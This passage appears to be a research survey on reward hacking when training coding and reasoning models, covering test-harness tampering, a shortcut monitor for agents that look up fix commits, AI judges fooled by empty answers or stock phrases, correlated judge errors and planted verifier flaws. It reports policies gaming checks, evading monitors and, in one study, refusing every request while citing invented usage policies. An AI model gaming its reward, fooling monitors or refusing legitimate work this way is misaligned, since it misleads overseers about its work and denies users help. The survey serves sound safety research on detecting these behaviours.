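At these rates, 825 of 10,000 rollouts would tamper with the harness. About 342 of those would pass the tests and 483 would fail. Harness tampering would make up 5.7% of the passing rollouts and 12.1% of the failing ones. Comparing the tests with a monitor wouldn't produce a disagreement on the 483 that fail either, because both would reject them. To find them, the investigator has to read every alarm from the monitor, including those on rollouts that earned no reward.

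The Qwen Team attributes the low pass rates to its hardened environment. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case from a small coding agent trained at Microsoft Research. Their system restored the original tests before grading, so weakening a test gained the agent nothing. They found hacking attempts in at most 3.0% of rollouts across the checkpoints they examined, and none produced a pass.

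Another explanation is that policies tamper with the harness when they are stuck, mainly on hard tasks. If honest rollouts pass only 30% of the time on those tasks, a pass rate of 41.47% with tampering would be a real advantage, although it is well below the overall average. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so it would reinforce the tampering. The Qwen Team compares each behaviour only with the average over all tasks, which leaves both explanations open. Comparing tampering and honest rollouts within each prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations.

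Failed attempts are worth recording even if they earn no reward, because they show what the policy would do if someone misconfigured the environment and the tests became editable again. *hacktrace* (2026) argues that training should penalise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed.

### The monitor and its changing list of patterns

For each rollout, Qwen's system logs the commands, network accesses, operations on the project's history, files opened or edited, and the final patch. The monitor compares this log with a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the commit that contains the fix. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak, and how to respond.

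In one logged rollout, an agent working on a Cloudflare tool decided that pull request 2388 contained the fix and requested its code changes from GitHub. A file comparison would miss this because the agent didn't alter any test.

When a rollout matches a pattern, training applies a token-level penalty that lowers the reward for the shortcut. The Qwen Team doesn't say how large the penalty is or which tokens receive it. The size matters because a small penalty might leave a successful shortcut with a positive advantage, while a large one would heavily punish legitimate rollouts flagged by mistake.

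The team also updated the list as the policy changed. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new rollouts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team added any recurring shortcut to the list before the next stretch. These updates are sensible because the policy keeps finding new shortcuts, but the sampling gives low priority to new forms of tampering that usually fail the tests and match no pattern on the list.

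### What changed in training

The Qwen Team compared a version of Qwen-Turbo trained with the monitor against an unmonitored baseline. The team called a passing rollout "hacked" if it also triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't. The percentages below are shares of all rollouts.

| Benchmark | Clean, unmonitored | Hacked, unmonitored | Clean, monitored | Hacked, monitored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
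| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 41.35% | 64.98% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 23.76% | 66.33% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 20.61% | 50.27% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 28.57% | 60.53% | 0.56% |

A hacked pass is a solution that the tests pass but the monitor flags as a hack. In the unmonitored model, hacked passes made up more than 40% of all passes on average, and more than half on SWE-bench Verified. The average pass rate, counting both clean and hacked passes, was 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored model.

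The training curves show the same problem developing. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high or even rise while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts, and the clean rate fell sharply late in training. Growing disagreement between the checks was again the warning sign.

The rise in clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53% probably overstates how much the model improved at programming. The clean rate counts a rollout as a failure if the agent looks up a fix, even if it could have solved the task without one. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore come from the model no longer looking up fixes for tasks it could already solve. Running both models without network access or project history would give a fairer comparison. The Qwen Team disabled network access for evaluation in a separate experiment on writing whole projects.

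A harder problem is that the same monitor set the penalty and labelled the hacks. Once the monitor affects the reward, training pushes the policy to avoid the monitor's patterns, either by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that aren't on the list. Both would lower the hacked rate. The fall in total passes suggests that the policy did give up something that had been helping it, and the regular reviews made evasion harder. But the evaluation doesn't include a second monitor or a sample of human labels that was kept out of training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that AI judges could miss hacks accompanied by reassuring comments or print statements, so evasion is a practical concern.

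The Qwen Team reports no false-alarm rate for the monitor either. After training, the monitor flagged only 1.31% of rollouts, so it can't have raised many false alarms on the trained policy. The rate could have been much higher earlier in training, because a penalty also teaches a policy to avoid harmless actions that trigger it, such as reading a project's history while debugging.

Results from other systems show how large the error could be. Kim and colleagues first searched for suspicious actions with fixed text patterns, which flagged 21.3% of rollouts. A majority vote of three language models confirmed hacking attempts in only 2.5%. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model on just 40 rollouts, giving it the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. The model missed 65% of hacks and flagged 62.5% of legitimate rollouts. Qwen's monitor has better evidence, including network logs,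 so it should do better. Checking it against a few hundred human-labelled rollouts from the unmonitored model would show how much better.

How much each check contributes is also unclear. The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* attributes the main improvement to the task judge and the monitor together, but the results table compares training with and without the monitor. The experiment with filtered tasks used a different version of Qwen-Turbo, and the paper gives no hacking rates for it. Separating the effects would take four runs from the same starting model: with neither check, with the judge alone, with the monitor alone, and with both. No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment, and an exact replication would be difficult because the Qwen Team used its own internal models.

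## AI judges as the second opinion: leniency, exploitable cues and shared errors

An AI judge can read almost anything a policy writes, so it is the obvious second verifier when another program can't do the check. How informative its disagreements are depends on its own errors. A lenient judge accepts tampered rollouts along with honest ones, so both verifiers agree and the tampering goes undetected. If the judge is too strict, it rejects correct work, and the false alarms make the real ones harder to find. When the judge makes the same mistakes as the verifier it is checking, their agreement is only weak evidence that a rollout is honest.

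### How often judges err, and how much they differ

In the earlier example with 10,000 rollouts, a judge with the error rates reported for MATH-500 caught 66 of the 100 tampered rollouts and raised about 697 false alarms. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is stricter. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates it would catch 98 of the 100 tampered rollouts but raise about 1,690 false alarms. Tampered rollouts would make up 5.5% of its alarms, compared with 8.7% for the lenient judge. It may catch fewer than 98, because the wrong responses in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to reject than answers that have already passed a rule checker.

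Judges also differ widely when they grade the same responses. In rubric-based training, a judge checks each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade one model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The researchers compared each verdict with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

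| Judge | Medical, wrongly accepted | Medical, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly accepted | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five leaned towards accepting. Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but in each row they and the rate of agreement add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all verdicts. The usual false-positive rate is a share of only the criteria that the panel rejected, so it must be higher. If the panel rejected two thirds of the medical criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% of them, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 56%.

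The spread also indicates how much damage a supplier could do by quietly swapping one judge for another. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen3-30B-A3B would raise the share of wrongly accepted medical criteria from 4.8% to 37.1%. A developer could check for a swap by having the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of old rollouts. Because the policy can't change those rollouts, a jump in acceptances would suggest that the judge had changed.

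Judges tend to differ more on hard cases, even though the top three in the table look interchangeable. Investigators most need a judge for disputed items. Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% (guessing gives 50%) on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items.

Judges released in 2026 show the same pattern in BAITBENCH, a set of data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts. For three of the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 350 of 360 runs (97%) in the two tasks with leaked data. In the third task, where the data contain no signal, they agreed on 160 of 180 runs (89%). GPT-5.4 labelled 42 of the 180 as hacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 26. GPT-5.4 was stricter on both its own model's runs and Claude's, so the gap doesn't look like favouritism.

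Some of the spread between judges comes only from where each one sets its cutoff. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, judges scored rollouts from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking, but they used different parts of the scale. The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each judge and environment, at the point where the judge flagged 5% of honest rollouts. An investigator can use this rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect. It produces the 215 false alarms in the 10,000-rollout example. The threshold would need to be rechecked during training because the policy's honest rollouts change.

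### Judging without the answer key

A judge given the reference answer only has to compare two answers, but any error in that reference carries over to its verdict, as the altered marbles problem showed. A judge without the reference avoids this problem but is much less reliable, because it has to work out whether the answer is right.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) examined the reference-free task with 15 models on mathematics, factual questions and reasoning in ordinary language. The judge read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict. Its true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the solutions got stronger. This is the result mentioned earlier that Gupta and Joshi quote.

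A drop that large would make the alarm nearly useless for detecting tampering. In the 10,000-rollout example, a judge that caught 68 of the 100 tampered rollouts would add 68 cases to the expected 215 false alarms, putting the total more than four standard deviations above the count for an honest run. A judge that caught 17 would raise the total by only about one standard deviation, too little to notice. This calculation overstates how well the reference-free judge would do, because that judge would also raise more than 215 false alarms.

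The study compared different models, not one policy at successive stages of training, so it doesn't show that a judge's catch rate will fall this far during a run. The rate probably fell because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes resemble sound work. Zhang's finding that DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged its own programs poorly is consistent with this explanation.

### Cues that win approval without an answer

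Judges accept some worthless responses because of a superficial feature. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, so every acceptance was a false positive. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results for four models from 2024. On average, o1 accepted 6.0% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. In the worst case, GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone 35% of the time.

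In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu later searched each judge's output distribution systematically and found cues that pushed the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound. More realistic cues, added to the end of a response, fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and Qwen- or Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

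The survey covers work up to September 2026 but gives no such rates for judges released that year. Progress since 2024 has probably lowered these rates, though not to zero. In the small test described earlier, gpt-oss-20b, a model from 2025, made one error, which was to accept an empty answer.

Policies can find these cues on their own. In one training run with a judge vulnerable to stock phrases, 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into one of those phrases. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Li, Wu and Liu then fine-tuned the judge on the cues they had found, which cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. The fine-tuning worked less well against new cues, and a fresh search found some that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the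 time.

Whether a cue matters for cross-checking depends on which verifier sets the reward. If the judge sets it, training reinforces the cue, as happened with Huang and colleagues' hacked verifier. A rule checker that rejects empty answers will then start to disagree with the judge. If rules or tests set the reward and the judge is only used for monitoring, the policy gains nothing by fooling the judge, so a judge with a known weakness can still help detect tampering.

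A malicious supplier who writes the reference solutions could include text aimed at any judge that reads them. The attacks above all work through the policy's response, so they provide little evidence about attacks through the reference solutions.

Rephrasing responses can test whether a judge rewards superficial cues, without a second judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. When researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing is meant to keep the content, so most of that 43% probably came from wording.

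Developers can also give the judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tests agents on simulated phone apps such as email and calendars. Rules check that the agent took every required action, in a permissible order and on time, and that fixed details such as identifiers match exactly. A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assesses only flexible text, such as the wording of a message. An agent can still try to manipulate the judge through that text, and the verifier includes checks against such hacking.

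On 450 hand-labelled runs, this combination had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. The judge alone had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, and its agreement with the labels was 0.72. These figures imply that about 139 of the runs were correct and that the judge alone accepted roughly 100 of the 311 wrong ones, while the combination accepted one or two. With the combination, an agent that overwhelmed the judge with text would still receive no reward unless it had also performed the right actions on the right items.

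The judge alone would also be a poor second opinion on the combination's verdicts. If their errors were independent, it would reject about 22 of the correct runs that the combination accepted and catch only one or two mistakes.

### When a judge sets the reward

Error rates on fixed outputs don't show how accurate a judge remains when a policy adapts to it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) replaced test execution with a judge on MBPP, the short Python tasks that Zhang also used. The judge read each program and its three tests and predicted which tests would pass, and those predictions set the reward. They also ran the tests to see where the judge was wrong. The model they trained was Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 on 90 held-out problems before training.

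| What set the reward | Best held-out score | Final held-out score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Executed tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the held-out score peaked at step 39 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Comparing its verdicts with the executed tests would have shown the wrong programs it accepted as disagreements in which the judge passed a program and the tests failed it.

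This resembles reward hacking, but Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found an exploit. They measured the judge's reward on training problems and the test scores on held-out ones, with one run per judge. Precision also falls whenever a policy gets worse, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

The larger judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most lenient of the five rubric judges in the table above. It did well here, perhaps because predicting the result of a short test is a much more definite task than deciding whether an essay meets a criterion. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one kind of task will hold for another.

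Random errors did much less damage than the smaller judge. Plesner and colleagues reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts with probability p. A reversed group has all its advantages multiplied by −1, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

which keeps the right sign as long as p is below one half. At p = 0.2 the policy stayed within one point of the run without errors, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three. These flips were fresh each time, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. A judge's mistakes recur, and a policy can learn to produce them.

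The growth of pass-side disagreement is easier to see in rubric-based training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and the panel of three regraded responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

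| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise coincided with a real loss of quality. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

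The size of the rise is harder to interpret. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits are genuine, so random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the total and the share can rise without any new exploit. However, counting only unanimous rejections makes the figures conservative. The panel is also not fully independent of the training judges, since GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI. Each setting had only one training run.

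*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a change in the same direction in three runs. It graded responses with Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, and with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% for the untrained model to between 44% and 46% after rubric training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls the same kind of disagreement the "overclaim fraction" and tracks it every 20 steps. Errors in the other direction can hide this disagreement in the gap between average scores, but they don't reduce the overclaim fraction.

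Using a better judge does not fix a bad rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric. When the same three models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding a fault. Two judges that applied this rubric perfectly would agree and both miss the problem. As with a corrupted answer key, the useful disagreement came from having judges work without the information that might be flawed.

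Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. Within each run, a measure based on this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward gave no such warning and was highest at or near the end of the run. However, the measure can't detect a bad rubric because it assumes the rubric is right.

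### When the second judge was fooled too

In all these runs, the stronger judges caught what the weaker one missed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a case where the stronger judge did not. They trained policies on general instructions, which have no single right answer. The judges were small Qwen3 models fine-tuned to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, some of which reasoned before giving a score. As the second opinion, gpt-oss-120b graded the finished policies.

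The judges that gave scores directly all led to reward hacking, though it happened later with larger judges. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, so comparing the two exposed the hacking.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In every output, it refused the user's request, cited a usage policy it had invented, and added a note approving of its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b still gave high marks after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this pattern.

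It also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower.

The reasoning judges' training probably contributed, because they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the resulting hacks no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. This difference was barely visible in the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed outputs. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.94 with the extra step and 85.10 without it.

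Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in making the judges. A developer who took three AI judges' approval as confirmation would have missed the hack. Reading a few outputs would have revealed it, and a simple check for refusals probably would have as well.

### Why nine judges count for about two

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of a response plus a bias plus random noise. If we subtract one judge's score from another's, the true quality cancels and the difference between their biases remains. Any bias that the judges share also cancels, so disagreement between the judges can't reveal it.

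*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much judges share. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The study calculates the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges and puts the average, r, into the formula used earlier for rollouts in a GRPO group:

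$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For the sentence pairs, the correlation r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, r was 0.440 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Adding judges barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.391 even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391).

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Differences in difficulty between pairs explain little of the correlation between judges' errors. When the study shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation dropped to 0.060.

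For an investigator, the cost appears when a second judge checks what the first one missed. Suppose each of two judges accepts a share q of tampered rollouts, and their errors on those rollouts have correlation r. The chance that both accept the same one is

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

If each judge misses 10% of tampered rollouts (q) and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.44, both miss about 5%, and the second judge would catch only about five of every ten tampered rollouts that the first misses, instead of nine. The correlation could be even higher for a policy that has trained against one of the judges, as the invented refusals suggest.

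Using judges from different companies helps surprisingly little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.456.

The exact figures may not carry over to reward checking, because no policy was being trained and people disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so some "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity is an unlikely explanation for the result, since RewardBench has definite answers and gave nearly the same one. The majority vote was right on 90.9% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and on 63.1% of the others, so a split panel is still a good reason to look closer.

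Better ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. On the sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 points below that prediction and about the same as its best single member. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority on those pairs, and its best result was closing 10.5% of the gap on another dataset. A method that accounts for correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, or about 1.4 points, but it did worse than majority voting on a different dataset, even though it used the correct answers to set its weights.

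CARE, a method that models the hidden causes of shared errors, has a better record. Gupta and Joshi report that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the superficial cues. They note that neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

Developers can use disagreement between judges directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science rubrics with several judges. They gave more weight to confident judges and left rollouts out of the GRPO update when the judges disagreed strongly. Plain averaging didn't beat the best single judge, but this method did, on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. However, a response that every judge wrongly scores highly still receives its full reward. A developer looking for tampering should also save the excluded rollouts,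 since they are the ones most worth reading.

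## Training runs with a known flaw in the reward and a second verifier watching

Researchers who plant a flaw in a verifier can choose a task where they know the correct verdict for every rollout. They can then track disagreement between the flawed verifier and a correct one from the first training step, without the uncertain labels that complicate most evidence about judges. However, the tasks are artificial, and the second verifier is usually better than any a developer could get.

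### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role, the target domain and any earlier violations. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others.

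There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if every feature in it is needed. Let E be the features an explanation cites and R all the features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason m. The exact verifier calculates

$$P = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

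and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. P is precision and Q is recall. One logged explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, so P was 0.375, Q was 1 and the true reward was 0.55. A faulty verifier that asked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it a perfect 1.00, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

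The researchers degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and trained Qwen3-4B in 15 runs of 150 steps each. A faulty verifier supplied the reward in 13 runs, and the exact verifier supplied it in the other two. The exact verifier also scored every rollout in all 15 runs. On 96 test cases from rules kept out of training, the true reward was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact reward.

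| Faulty verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Average score error | True reward after each run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no precision term | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
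| Noise, 15% | The same at 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same at 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | Uses access rules with one deleted | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | Uses a Claude Haiku model to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by citing more and more features. At the end of the first sufficiency run, the faulty verifier gave an average score of 0.940 on the test cases, while the true reward was 0.667. The gap between the two scores widened from the first steps. Within the first third of training, the policies in both sufficiency runs were citing more features than those in any other run. Their explanations got slightly shorter over the same period, so a monitor for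 unusually long answers would have missed the hack.

The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by often giving every explanation in a group the same reward. Nearly all the explanations stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal.

The size of the disagreement was a poor guide to harm. With a rule missing, the faulty verifier's scores were 0.31 to 0.38 below the exact verifier's at the end of training, a wider gap than the 0.23 for the outcome-only verifier. The policy was still about as good as those trained on the exact reward, because the faulty scores ranked explanations roughly correctly and GRPO-style training uses only comparisons within a group. An investigator should therefore worry more about a faulty verifier whose scores rise further and further above the second verifier's than about one whose scores stay steadily below them.

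The AI judge did no measurable harm, but only one run used it, and its task was easy. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the reward from them.

### How well an audit predicted the damage

The two columns of errors in the table come from an audit that needs no training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier texts with known cited features, some faithful, some padded and some with no reasons at all. Selection error is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. They then related it to damage, meaning how far a run's true reward ended below the exact-reward average:

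$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which the rollouts in a group got different rewards. The best-fitting β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low, so scoring too high seemed more than twice as harmful for the same amount of misranking.

That comparison depends heavily on u, since refitting the published values without it gives slopes of about 0.60 and 0.76, which reverses their order. This is largely due to the outcome-only run, whose verifier ranked explanations almost at random but rarely updated the policy. The 15% noise verifier, which scored too low, had a similar selection error to the sufficiency verifier and did about as much damage.

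The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs had finished, so their second implementation, which used different training software, is a fairer test. For the sufficiency verifier, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the observed damage was 0.084. For the outcome-only verifier, it predicted 0.389, and the observed damage was 0.033. Verifiers that score too high again looked more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 (no difference) to 10.5.

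The disagreement between the verifiers replicated much better. Across all the setups, including one with a second model, the sufficiency verifier finished 0.14 to 0.31 above the exact one. The damage it caused was positive in all ten runs of the second implementation and clearly distinguishable from zero in seven. This kind of audit can reveal what a policy is likely to exploit, but these results don't support using it to forecast how much performance a developer will lose.

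A flaw can also go unnoticed when the policy is weak. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage from the sufficiency verifier at first (0.017), but the damage rose to 0.087 after more preliminary training on examples. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar when their original judge survived training despite a known weakness.

A combined score can hide a hack even from an exact verifier. The researchers tested the trained models on five real access policies from public software projects. The model trained on the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of all the models, because citing many features lowers the score only slightly on those policies. A developer who tracked precision separately would have had a better chance of noticing the hack.

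### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

The 15% noise applies to each of ten features, so it corrupts about 80% of rollouts (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The damage it did therefore doesn't contradict Plesner and colleagues' finding that a policy coped well when a fifth of its groups had reversed verdicts. To compare random and systematic errors fairly, researchers need to inject both into the same task.

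Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using a variant of GRPO with 256 rollouts per step. A calculator supplied the correct verdict on every rollout. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
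|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

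Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic rejections also did little harm to accuracy, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language-detection program misclassify the text.

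Systematic acceptances did far more damage. When a verifier accepts any answer containing a word the policy can easily write, the policy soon puts that word in nearly every rollout. All the rollouts in a group then get the same reward, so learning stops. This explains the plateau in the run where the policy added "Certainly" to the start of otherwise sensible working. The policy could still do arithmetic, but the reward gave it little signal to improve.

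When the word "python" was rewarded, the policy learned to answer with Python-like code and made-up output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. Rewarding the word also rewarded the invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They take the rollouts that contain a trigger t, calculate each one's advantage under the correct verifier, and average them:

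$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of rollouts containing the trigger, and A* is the advantage each would have received with correct rewards. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo on about 60 different three-word triggers, one run per trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

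| Trigger | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Training plateaus when the trigger accompanies good work and collapses when a common trigger accompanies bad work. In the run with "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. If a trigger that accompanies bad work is rarer, it can fade before the policy learns to exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

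The verifier's error rate before training does not predict these results well. In another experiment, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer, which halved its range. The narrower range contained fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed answers consistently in one direction.

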